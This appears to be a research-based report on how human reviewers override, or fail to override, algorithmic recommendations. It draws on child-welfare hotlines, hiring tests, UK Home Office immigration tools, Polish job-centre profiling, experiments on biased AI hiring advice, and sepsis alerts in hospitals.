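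| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Workers investigated | County then offered services |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than it should have been | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct, or higher than it should have been | About 30% | 15% |

The last column gives the share of investigated reports in which a social worker decided to open a case after visiting the family. Workers were twice as likely to investigate when the score understated the risk, and those investigations were more than three times as likely to lead to services. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, workers investigated the highest-risk reports about as often as they did when the label appeared. When scores were too high, there was no such clear pattern except at the very top of the scale.

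A worker who ignored the score and read the family's records would also appear to be correcting it, so the study can't show that anyone noticed a particular score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that workers had heard the call and could look up the correct records in a separate system. The workers had also learned the job before the county introduced the score, and might have been less capable without that experience.

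The errors were also unusually easy to correct. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right data. Workers could find that data, so they could compensate for the error. The study provides much less evidence on whether they could tell when a correctly calculated score was a bad prediction. The higher rate of services is some evidence that they investigated the right families, but it covers only the families they chose to investigate.

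The tool didn't explain its scores or display the facts behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if it had, workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the displayed facts and stopped looking at the original records. Their results show that reviewers who have another source of evidence can make useful overrides even when the system gives no reasons.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of criminal courts in Maryland, where people had made errors in calculating the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Whether people corrected an error depended partly on its direction, as it did at the hotline.

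A later study, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), looked at child-abuse hotlines whose models predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home. It found high-risk cases that workers recognised but that this outcome didn't fully capture. For example, a family with a history of drug abuse may need a visit and some help even if nobody would consider removing the child. If the county counted an investigation as a mistake whenever the child stayed at home, it would underestimate its workers' precision and push them towards investigating only families from which it was likely to remove a child.

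### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The best-known evidence against overrides comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still hire a lower-rated applicant ahead of a higher-rated one. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who made more of these exceptions made worse hires on average, judged by how long the hires stayed in the job.

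If managers had made exceptions mainly because they had information the test didn't capture, hires should have been better where managers made more exceptions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. Their result concerns the average effect of discretion, so some exceptions may still have been well worth making. A manager who made only his best exceptions might well have made better hires than by following the test alone.

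The two studies also make different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare cases and find that workers departed more often from wrong scores than from right ones, while Hoffman, Kahn and Li compare managers and find that those who departed more often from the recommendations did worse. Both findings can be true of the same people. A reviewer whose overrides catch mistakes a quarter more often than chance has some ability to spot them, but would still do harm by overriding a third of the recommendations of a system that is usually right.

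Still, the two groups' overrides probably did differ in usefulness, and the most obvious reason is that the reviewers had different information. A hotline worker has spoken to someone who knows the family, so she may have information that the software lacks. A hiring manager has usually interviewed the applicant, which seems to give him extra information but may tell him little about how the applicant will do the job, as the medical school in Houston found.

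Managers and hotline workers also have different incentives. A manager can favour an applicant he likes, or one who can start on Monday, and the firm bears most of the cost if she leaves after a month. A hotline worker gains little by turning down a high-scoring report and has to persuade a supervisor first. Neither gets good feedback, since the manager can't see how long the people he passed over would have stayed, and hotline staff may never hear about a child whose report they wrongly turned down.

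The kind of task may matter too. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, studies of automation bias have mostly involved diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, while studies of algorithm aversion have mostly involved predicting behaviour. When nobody can predict reliably, even a good system makes many visible mistakes, and people abandon it too readily. Hiring tests are predictions of this kind. The hotline scores were too, but the fault replaced facts with zeros, and finding a missing fact is closer to diagnosis. The kind of task may explain as much of the contrast between the two studies as information, incentives and feedback do, and we can't separate these explanations with only two studies.

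For screening, this suggests that reviewers should override readily when they find a factual mistake or have information the system lacks, and be more suspicious of their overrides when they only have a different impression of the same file.

### A tool that asks for reasons only when staff disagree

How often reviewers override a system also depends on how much effort it takes. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool to recommend people for immigration enforcement. The tool uses fixed rules rather than machine learning. Among other things, it identifies people whom staff could start preparing to remove from the country and people who could report to the authorities digitally. A caseworker accepts each recommendation, rejects it or puts it on hold.

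The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted training guides through freedom-of-information requests. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a formal complaint about the tool, describes how the two main choices differ. In the rules for preparing removals, they work like this:

| | Accept the recommendation | Reject the recommendation |
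|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | Caseworker must pick one from a menu and may add a comment |
| Further work | Caseworker must enter the action in the main casework system | Caseworker must update the main system so that IPIC doesn't recommend the person again |
| Time to change the decision | 5 days | 20 days |

Privacy International argues that these differences push staff to accept recommendations without much thought, especially when the department has a backlog to clear. To reject a recommendation, a caseworker has to choose an explanation from a menu, which is more than she has to do to accept it. She also has four times as long to reverse a rejection as an acceptance. If she accepts a recommendation to start removing the wrong person, she has only five days to reverse her decision in IPIC.

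*Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection and freedom of information regulator, records a different account of the tool from the Home Office. The department told the regulator that IPIC only makes recommendations, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Nothing happens to a person until a member of staff enters the action in the main casework system. The department also checks a random sample of data from its rules once a year.

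The Commissioner accepted this explanation, but he was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, not how carefully its caseworkers review recommendations. Privacy International had blamed "punishing targets and casework backlogs" for the pressure on staff in an earlier article, *Automating the hostile environment*. The absence of targets for accepting recommendations answers part of this criticism, but a caseworker with a long queue still has a reason to prefer the quicker button.

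It is unclear whether the procedure reduced overrides. The Home Office's evaluation of a pilot noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working. Privacy International takes this as a sign of the risk of rubber-stamping, but staff would also accept more recommendations if the new ones were better. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to review a sample of accepted recommendations and count how many were wrong. The published part of the evaluation doesn't include such a count.

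A related tool limited overrides in a simpler way. For people on immigration bail with a GPS ankle tag, it recommended either keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracking device. According to Privacy International, it never recommended ending the monitoring, and the forms it generated had no text for doing so. Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, the Home Office carried out 1,768 reviews and ended monitoring in 0.9% of them, or about 16. Few people may have qualified, but a caseworker who thought someone should not be monitored at all would have had to work around the form to say so.

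The checks on those decisions also seem to have been uneven. The training guide suggests that if a caseworker decided to switch somebody to the handheld device, a quality check could send the decision back for amendment, but if she decided to keep the tag, the check produced only a feedback report. Caseworkers therefore had reason to expect more trouble over a lenient decision than a strict one. The Home Office says it stopped using this tool in August 2023, although Privacy International cites a letter from May 2024 that mentions an automated recommendation.

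### Clerks who changed one profile in a hundred

Poland's job centres provide the clearest example of a very low override rate. Their software used personal data and interview answers to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a German institute for internet research, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Clerks could refuse the result but did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's decision to scrap the system.

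Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail, and they feared trouble from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. AlgorithmWatch points to a contradiction in the design, because the Ministry of Labour presented the tool as advisory but also wanted its offices to make decisions more uniformly. A clerk who takes standardisation seriously will see an override as a failure to follow the rules.

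Government policy, the organisation of the office, professional norms and the technology all helped shape how clerks in the Polish job centres supervised the profiles. Training clerks to think more carefully would not have given them more time or made their supervisors more forgiving. Most discussion of low override rates nevertheless concentrates on how reviewers think. *How context matters* (2025), an article about frontline staff in welfare offices, observes that earlier research had focused on the cognitive limitations that lead people to rely too much on automated decisions.

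An override rate of 1% doesn't prove that the clerks failed to correct the system's errors. They could have corrected every error if only 1% of the profiles were wrong, but at most a tenth of the errors if 10% were wrong. The error rate was probably well above 1%, because a third of all unemployed people were assigned to one profile based on a short interview, but we can't confirm this from the published override rate.

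Clerks may also have influenced the results earlier in the process. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how they asked open-ended questions and matched each reply to a standard answer from a list that the ministry advised them to conceal. According to HIIG, the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. A clerk who expected an unfair profile could have picked a different answer to avoid needing an override. That choice would not have required approval or appeared in the statistics.

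In Allegheny, workers also answered to supervisors, but they still overrode about a third of the mandatory labels. Timing may explain part of the difference from Poland. Allegheny workers shared the responsibility because they got a supervisor's approval before turning down a report, while Polish clerks had to worry about defending their decisions alone months later. If so, a quick second opinion at the time of the decision could make overrides easier, even though it adds a step.

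### Asking for reasons in both directions

An obvious remedy for a lopsided procedure is to ask for a reason whichever way the reviewer decides. To see what this would change, suppose a reviewer weighs mistakes as the organisation does, with $r = 10$, and overturns any rejection that has more than a 9% chance of being wrong. The organisation then requires a form for each override, and filling it in bothers her as much as two needless reinstatements. She will now overturn a rejection only if

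$$10p > (1-p) + 2, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{3}{11} \approx 27\%.$$

Her 200 overrides might fall to 60, of which 24 are right. Sixteen suitable people she would have reinstated without the form would stay rejected. If each suitable person reinstated adds 10 units and each unsuitable one subtracts 1, the value of her overrides would fall from 240 to 204. Her manager might well think that the form had improved her judgement, because her precision would double from 20% to 40%.

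If she had to fill in the same form to confirm a rejection, the 2 would appear on both sides of the inequality and cancel, and she would go back to her original 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to account for their decisions. In Poland, clerks expected to be held accountable only for departing from the profile, which made them more likely to follow it.

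Requiring reviewers to give reasons for confirmations as well as overrides takes a lot of time when almost every recommendation is right. At 20 seconds each, giving reasons for 9,000 confirmed rejections would take 50 hours, and most of them would amount to "I agree". The Home Office found that staff chose "reason not listed" disproportionately often when they rejected a recommendation, and its evaluation proposed changing the menu of reasons. Reviewers who have to justify thousands of routine confirmations are likely to find a similar shortcut soon.

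The organisation could ask about a random 3% of confirmations instead, which would take about an hour and a half. Reviewers would still have to fill in a form for every override but only rarely for a confirmation. Asking about only 3% of overrides as well would make a form equally likely for either decision, but the organisation would then get about six explanations from 200 overrides. It may be better to make overrides almost effortless to explain. The reviewer could click on the fact she thinks is wrong, such as "licence not shown", and the software could record the click as both the override and the reason for it.

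The choice that risks the worse mistake should sometimes take more effort. Allegheny makes it harder to turn down a report with a high risk score, because missing a child in danger is the worse mistake. By the same logic, accepting the system's recommendation would take an extra step when a mistaken acceptance could lead to someone's detention. In hiring, a mistaken override usually leads only to an unnecessary interview, so reinstating an applicant should be at least as easy as leaving her rejected.

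### Learning from logged overrides

Using overrides to find faults in the system can also help people whose files the reviewer never opens. In the running example, the system wrongly rejects 18 applicants because it can't read their foreign licences, and a random audit would probably miss them all. A reviewer with a recall of 40% would reinstate about seven. If the log shows seven overrides with the reason "foreign licence not recognised", a developer can repair the software, which would correct the other 11 rejections and prevent the same error in later rounds.

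The Home Office says its menu of reasons has a similar purpose, to identify problems in IPIC's rules and data. That purpose justifies asking caseworkers for a reason only when they reject a recommendation. Heavy use of "reason not listed" defeats it, because nobody could learn anything about foreign licences from seven overrides with that label.

Staff need a working way to get errors corrected, which another Home Office system lacked. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* concerns Helios, a border watchlist system that the department launched in October 2024. Border staff couldn't correct records themselves and had no dedicated way of reporting errors. The department had also told them not to include personal information in their reports, which made it almost impossible to tell which record needed correcting. In the first ten days, staff sent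 87 requests to a team that could no longer make the changes.

The department introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025. By March 2026, staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Staff were not overriding recommendations, and a wrong record is easier to establish than a wrong judgement about an applicant. But they had been working with the same data for a year, and the errors surfaced in large numbers only once reporting them led to corrections.

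During the Allegheny fault, workers departed more often from wrong scores than from right ones, but their individual decisions did not fix the tool for later families. A weekly list of the reports on which workers disagreed most sharply with the score might have led somebody to compare the tool's inputs with the records and find the zeros sooner.

Feeding overrides straight back into the model as examples of correct decisions is riskier. With a precision of 20%, four out of five of those examples would be wrong. The organisation could first interview the reinstated applicants and train the model on the results. Each reinstatement also gives the organisation information about a kind of applicant whose performance it would otherwise never observe.

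In their 2021 hotline study, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a more selective way to learn from people's decisions. They train one model to predict what the workers will decide, and estimate how much each worker's past decisions influenced each prediction. If the model is confident and its prediction draws on many workers rather than one or two, they infer that the workers agree about cases of that kind. A second model then learns from the workers' decisions in those cases and from recorded outcomes in the rest. In their tests, this made the model significantly more precise on high-risk cases that the recorded outcome had missed.

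The method needs only one decision per case, so an organisation could apply it to records it already has. It also partly addresses the problem of selective labels, because the model can learn from consistent decisions about cases whose outcomes nobody observed. But people can also agree because they share a mistake or a prejudice, and the researchers warn that nobody can tell from the data alone when this has happened. If every reviewer distrusts employment gaps, the model will learn to mark applicants down for them, and its recommendations will then match the reviewers' decisions more often.

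## Whether reviewers notice discriminatory rejections

A model that has learned to mark applicants down for employment gaps will reject a larger share of women than men if women's records contain more gaps. A reviewer checking those rejections one at a time may find nothing wrong, because the gap is in the file, the software counted it the same way for everyone, and an employer could plausibly care about it.

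Discrimination may not show in a rejected applicant's file, whereas an ordinary mistake, such as a licence that the software failed to read, often does. The evidence of discrimination is in how the system treated other people. A reviewer would have to compare a rejected woman with men who had similar records, but a queue that contains only rejections leaves out the men who went forward. The reviewer would also have to remember hundreds of files well enough to notice that one objection comes up more often for one group.

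There is little research on how well reviewers notice discriminatory rejections. Kaya and Bogers (2026) write that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions are still scarce.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States choose candidates for interview. Each person reviewed four sets of five résumés and had four minutes per set to pick three candidates. Each set had two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates, all about equally qualified, and a fifth candidate who was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

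For the first set, participants had no AI. For the other three, they saw ticks and crosses from a simulated AI. In one set it recommended one candidate from each group, and in another it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. In the remaining set its bias was moderate, at a level the researchers had measured in three real language models, or the mirror image of that level. These were the results for high-status jobs, such as sales engineer:

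| AI's recommendations | Chance that people chose more white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people favoured white candidates almost exactly as often as it did (75% of the time, compared with 74% for the AI).

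The press made the 90% figure sound more general than it is. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, calls the participants recruiters, but they came from an online panel and most had little or no experience of hiring or managing staff. The figure also applies only to the most extreme bias.

Following the AI was fairly reasonable in this experiment, because participants had to leave out one of four good candidates and its tick was a harmless way to break the tie. The experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a strong Black candidate for a weaker white one. Each participant also saw only two biased sets, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. But many real screening decisions are close to ties, and a reviewer who lets the software settle all of them will pass on its bias in full.

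In an exploratory analysis, people who said the AI's advice was unimportant still followed it in some cases. Severe bias shifted their choices by an average of 4 percentage points when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it reversed them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the familiar bias was more obvious. If so, reviewers may resist the kinds of discrimination they have heard about but miss less familiar kinds.

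Some participants took an implicit-association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. Such tests, which employers already use in bias training, measure how quickly people sort words, names and faces to see whether they associate a racial group with high or low status. Participants who took the test first made 13% more choices that ran against stereotypes, such as preferring Black candidates for high-status jobs. None of the comparisons between specific groups was statistically significant, and the researchers report no sign that the effect depended on what the AI had recommended. The test may have made people's choices a little less stereotyped in general, but it doesn't seem to have helped them detect a biased tool.

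### Words that stand in for gender

Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study saw no reasons for the ticks and crosses. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people correct a gender bias. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each one and made six mistakes, all of which fitted a gender stereotype. It took three women professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

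Everyone saw the same AI recommendations. One group saw only these, a second also saw highlights on job-related words that had influenced the AI, such as "research", and a third saw highlights on words that predict gender, such as "husband".

The gendered highlights led to more overrides but not more accurate ones. Overrides were 4.5 percentage points more common than with job-related highlights, according to Texas McCombs, which attributes the increase to suspicion of bias. People were right 58.0% of the time with gendered highlights, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 59.5% with no explanation, but these differences were not significant.

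The gendered highlights did make the errors more equal. Without explanations, people mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, but only 22% of the men. Gendered highlights cut that gap from about 19 points to 10, while job-related highlights widened it. People who saw the gendered highlights were more likely to call a woman a professor, whatever her job was.

An employer worried about rejecting suitable women might accept that tradeoff, since it would bring back some of them along with some unsuitable ones. But it works only if the system errs against women, as the reviewer assumes. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that including gender in a model can sometimes leave women better off, and a reviewer who overrides the system whenever gender appears in an explanation could undo that benefit.

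The gendered vocabulary also included "dance", "art" and "engineering", which look neutral but are strongly correlated with gender. Suppose a system takes ten points off for "dance", which appears in 20% of women's résumés and 2% of men's. If equal numbers of men and women apply, ten out of every eleven people it penalises are women. Every explanation would read "dance: −10", which is accurate and doesn't mention gender. A language model might describe the same penalty as "limited technical interests", which sounds even more like a job requirement.

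Participants rated the AI's fairness at 3.5 out of 5 when they saw job-related words and 2.5 when they saw gendered ones, although its recommendations were the same. Those who thought it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who thought it fairest. The share of overrides that were correct was about the same at every level of perceived fairness. A vendor could exploit this by deliberately displaying only harmless-looking words, a practice known as fairwashing, which would probably reduce overrides without making the system any fairer.

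The kind of model may matter as well. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes another experiment on guessing occupations from biographies, in which people working with a neural network were less gender-biased than either the people or the network alone. The opposite happened with a simpler model based only on which words appear.

### Professionals who knew about the bias

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that reviewers may let discrimination through even when they notice it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

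The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected the grade, so a woman might have two minus signs next to "Female". The researchers also told the group with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

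The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Professionals who worked without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women among those who used the generic AI.

Neither AI had much influence on any single choice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team that ran the study, wrote in an early account that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". But if people would otherwise choose men and women equally often, a tool that raises the men's share to 55% would lead them to choose 550 men and 450 women in 1,000 choices, and someone who makes 12 of those choices is unlikely to notice the difference.

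The 55% is much lower than Wilson and colleagues' 90%, probably because the applicants in each pair could differ in age, education, income and interview score. This gave the professionals other information to judge by, and they often trusted their own opinion of the applicants.

Money may explain why the warning didn't make people more wary of the generic AI. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI than they did by using their own judgement. Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who said they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Some participants may therefore have noticed the discrimination but not thought it was their job to correct it. An organisation that wants reviewers to disregard a model's penalty for being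 female has to tell them, and preferably should remove the penalty.

Reviewers also have their own preferences, and a reviewer who shares the system's bias does a poor job of checking for it. Professionals' stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices about equally with and without AI. *When Stereotypes GTG* also cites a study of rental housing bids in which people who made more gender-biased decisions without AI were more likely to rely on a gendered AI.

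### What selection rates show

Suppose half of the 10,000 applicants in the running example are women, and the system treats the two groups differently:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Suitable | 250 | 250 |
| Advanced | 320 | 480 |
| Suitable but rejected | 80 | 20 |

Mistaken rejections are again too rare for a reviewer to see the pattern. There are about two in every 100 rejected women's files and perhaps none in 100 rejected men's files. The stated reasons wouldn't help much, because "employment gap" would be just as true in a man's file as in a woman's.

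The selection rate is the share of a group that goes forward, here 6.4% of women and 9.6% of men. The overall rate is 8%, so the difference between the groups, measured in standard errors, is

$$z = \frac{0.096 - 0.064}{\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92 \times \left(\frac{1}{5{,}000} + \frac{1}{5{,}000}\right)}} \approx 5.9.$$

If the system selected women and men at the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap this wide far less often than once in a million times. The organisation can find the gap without reading any files, but it needs to know each applicant's gender. It would also need about 1,100 women and 1,100 men to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

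Comparing the rates at which men and women advance doesn't prove whether a system is fair. A fair system would have advanced more men if more of the men had been suitable, and the employer can't check this because it doesn't know how many suitable people it rejected. A system with equal rates may also be unfair. It could advance 400 women and 400 men but choose the women badly, so that only 170 of the women were suitable, compared with 230 of the men. It would still have rejected 80 suitable women and 20 suitable men.

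Testers can rule out differences in qualifications by giving the system the same résumé with different identities, as Karvonen and Marks did. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, uses seven versions of each résumé. One has no signs of identity, and the other six each add a phrase such as "Arab female software engineer".

Wilson and colleagues used a similar method to set the moderate bias in their experiment. They attached white, Black, Asian and Hispanic names and student groups to the same work histories, and three models ranked the résumés for 16 jobs. Among the top 10%, white candidates did significantly better than Black candidates in 44 of 48 comparisons. Comparing the groups revealed this bias, but participants, who saw a few résumés at a time, reproduced it almost unchanged.

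However, swapping identities can miss discrimination through neutral-looking proxies. If the system penalises employment gaps, a woman's résumé will score the same with a man's name on it, because the gap is still there. Comparing selection rates would reveal the effect, but not its cause or which women to reinstate.

Explanations are more useful for noticing discrimination if the organisation counts the reasons they give. Suppose "employment gap" is the main reason for 30% of the women's rejections and 8% of the men's. A reviewer could see that difference in a table of reasons by gender, but not in any single file. The organisation could then audit the "employment gap" rejections to check whether gaps make applicants unsuitable. This takes less work than comparing error rates for all rejected women and men, which would require reading roughly 1,000 files from each group and take over 100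 hours.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues' full report on the experiment, recommends monitoring the decisions that people and AI reach together and giving decision-makers data on their own biases. The system's selection rates alone would not show whether reviewers were narrowing or widening the gap. Suppose an even-handed reviewer reinstates 200 people and finds 40% of the suitable applicants the system had rejected in each group. She would bring back about 113 women and 87 men, and 48 suitable women and 12 suitable men would stay rejected. After her review, 8.7% of women and 11.3% of men would go forward, closing only about a sixth of the gap.

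## How trust and reliance change with months of use

A reviewer who closes only a sixth of the gap between women and men in her first round of applications may close more of it by her tenth if she learns where the system goes wrong. She may also close none of it, if she gets so used to sound rejections that she stops looking for bad ones. Most experiments end too soon to show which is more likely.

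*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials from 2023 to mid-2026 in which people made repeated decisions with an algorithm's help. The median trial had 28 decisions per person, which someone reviewing rejections at three minutes a file would make in under an hour and a half. Only 51 of the trials (18.6%) examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or lingered after people lost access to it. That count may be slightly off, because an AI tool made the first pass through the papers and Wang corrected its answer to this question for 36 trials.

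In some experiments, people are also told after every case whether the system was right, which reviewers of rejections seldom find out. This matters because people in Jones and colleagues' experiments adjusted to an unreliable adviser only when they had such feedback. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), recent reviews found no consensus on how to judge whether reliance is appropriate over repeated interactions.

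### Four effects of repeated exposure

Suppose an organisation starts showing some of its reviewers the system's verdicts and reasons. In the sixth month it compares four groups by the share of false rejections they find. The figures are invented:

| Help in months 1 to 5 | Help in month 6 | False rejections found |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50% |
| No | Yes | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 45% |
| Yes | No | 40% |

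Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that this comparison would reveal. Let $Y(h,z)$ be the average result in month six, where $h$ is 1 if reviewers had help in all the earlier months and 0 if they never had it, and $z$ is 1 if they have help now. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{global effect} &= Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = 45 - 50 = -5\\
\text{immediate effect} &= Y(0,1) - Y(0,0) = 60 - 50 = +10\\
\text{habituation effect} &= Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) = 45 - 60 = -15\\
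\text{skilling effect} &= Y(1,0) - Y(0,0) = 40 - 50 = -10
\end{aligned}$$

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If a display had an immediate effect of +10 points and a habituation effect of −15 points within six months, it would leave reviewers five points worse off. A short experiment would mostly measure the immediate gain, so the organisation would adopt the display.

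People may instead do worse when they first get the system's help and better once they are used to it, in which case Wang and Baiocchi suggest letting them practise on realistic cases before they make real decisions. If the benefit fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or offering help only on the cases where people are most likely to find it useful. A benefit might fade because reviewers are agreeing with everything or ignoring everything. Whether the effects are positive or negative doesn't show the reason, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the reviewers.

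The choice of result matters as well. One of Wang and Baiocchi's models describes growing automation bias, in which people become readier to follow a recommendation whether or not it is right. If a share $\mu$ of recommendations is right and people follow a share $q$ of them, their accuracy is

$$\mu q + (1-\mu)(1-q).$$

Of the 9,200 rejections in the running example, 98.9% are right. Suppose a reviewer agrees with right and wrong rejections at the same rate. If that rate rises from 90% to 95%, her accuracy rises from 89% to 94%, but the number of suitable people she finds among the rejected falls from ten to five. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would conclude that she was improving with experience.

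### Trials that can separate the effects

The most common trial design in the review gives some people help throughout and others none. This measures the global effect efficiently, but it can't measure habituation or skilling because nobody starts or stops using the system partway through.

Another 52 trials randomised each decision, so that the same person had help with some cases and not others. This is convenient but can bias the results, because habits formed on the assisted cases carry over to the unassisted ones, and people get less exposure than they would in real use. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, if a system is right 75% of the time and long exposure makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, their accuracy eventually rises by 10 points. A trial that offers help on half of the cases would measure only five of those points. If people instead grow tired of the system's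 mistakes and ignore it, the trial would overstate how useful the system is.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" study design, in which some people always have help, some never do, some gain it at different times, and the rest lose it at different times. With five periods there are ten possible schedules, and their illustration divides 20 people among them. An organisation already introducing a new display could do much of this by starting different reviewers in different months and later withdrawing the display from a few of them.

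The drawback of the double wedge is that it needs many people. In simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision only when there were enough decision-makers. It needed at least about 175 when past exposure had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when the influence was weak. Few organisations have that many reviewers. The method also assumes that reviewers don't influence one another, which is unlikely if they share an office. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole teams or sites in that case, which requires even more people.

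### Learning from the system's errors

People can learn how much to rely on a system by seeing where it succeeds and fails. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Kahr and colleagues had people estimate jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. The researchers varied whether the AI was accurate and whether its explanations resembled a person's. People trusted the accurate AI more than the inaccurate one. Over the 20 cases, their stated trust in the accurate AI rose and their reliance on it did not decline. Human-like explanations made no overall difference, but they increased trust in the accurate AI.

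This result is encouraging for explanations because the extra trust went to the AI that deserved it, but 20 cases is a short series. Kahr and colleagues also ran a field study, summarised in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Unlike reviewers of rejections, they could presumably see how many of the AI's plans worked out.

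The feedback a reviewer gets may mislead her. If she reinstates 200 rejected applicants and 40 are suitable, she learns after the interviews that 160 of her overrides were mistakes, but she never learns about the 60 suitable applicants she left rejected. This feedback encourages her to override less, even if her overrides did more good than harm.

### After a conspicuous failure

One bad mistake may change people's behaviour more than a long record of good decisions. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which an algorithm's early errors made people sceptical, and they later relied on it too little. Two systems with the same error rate could therefore earn quite different reputations, depending on when their errors happened. Kahr and colleagues based their jail-term experiment on the premise that trust is fragile and often slow to recover.

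A single failure is usually weak evidence about how often a system fails. If an audit found three mistakes in 300 rejections and the reviewer then hears of a fourth, her estimate of the error rate should rise from 1% to about 1.3%. If the failure reveals a cause, her estimate should rise much more for cases that share it. A reviewer who learns that the system rejected an excellent electrician because it couldn't read a foreign licence has good reason to reopen every file with a foreign licence, but little reason to doubt the rest.

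Reviewers are more likely to lose faith in a hiring system's approvals than in its rejections, because they hear about new employees who can't do the job but rarely learn that a rejected applicant would have done it well. The mistakes they notice aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. If they respond by becoming stricter with everyone, they will reject even more suitable applicants.

### Habituation to frequent alerts

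Hospitals have the best records of how people respond to an automated system over a long period. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing it. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) studied one such system, TREWS, at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins group, for 11 months to two years at each. When TREWS flagged a patient, an icon appeared in the patient list. A doctor or other senior clinician could click on it, see the factors behind the alert, and record whether the patient had sepsis.

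| | Patient encounters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TREWS raised an alert | 31,591 | 6.7% of all encounters |
| Clinician recorded a judgement | 28,243 | 89% of alerts |
| Clinician confirmed sepsis | 10,644 | 38% of judgements |
| Clinician dismissed the alert | 17,599 | 62% of judgements |

Staff judged 73% of alerts within three hours, so they clearly had not stopped responding. But this figure covers the whole period, so it can't show whether attention faded between the first month and the last. Hospital teams received weekly emails about how staff were using the alerts, so the data needed to check for a trend should have existed.

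In the study by Henry and colleagues, clinicians were less likely to respond promptly to an alert when their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours, as one would expect if frequent alerts wear people out. But clinicians who had recently used the tool were 22% more likely than others to respond promptly, and less likely to dismiss an alert for a patient who did have sepsis. Familiarity may have made the tool easier to use or taught people that it was worth using. Or people who liked the tool from the start may have used it more, which the study can't rule out. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers were entitled to revenue from the company that licensed the system.

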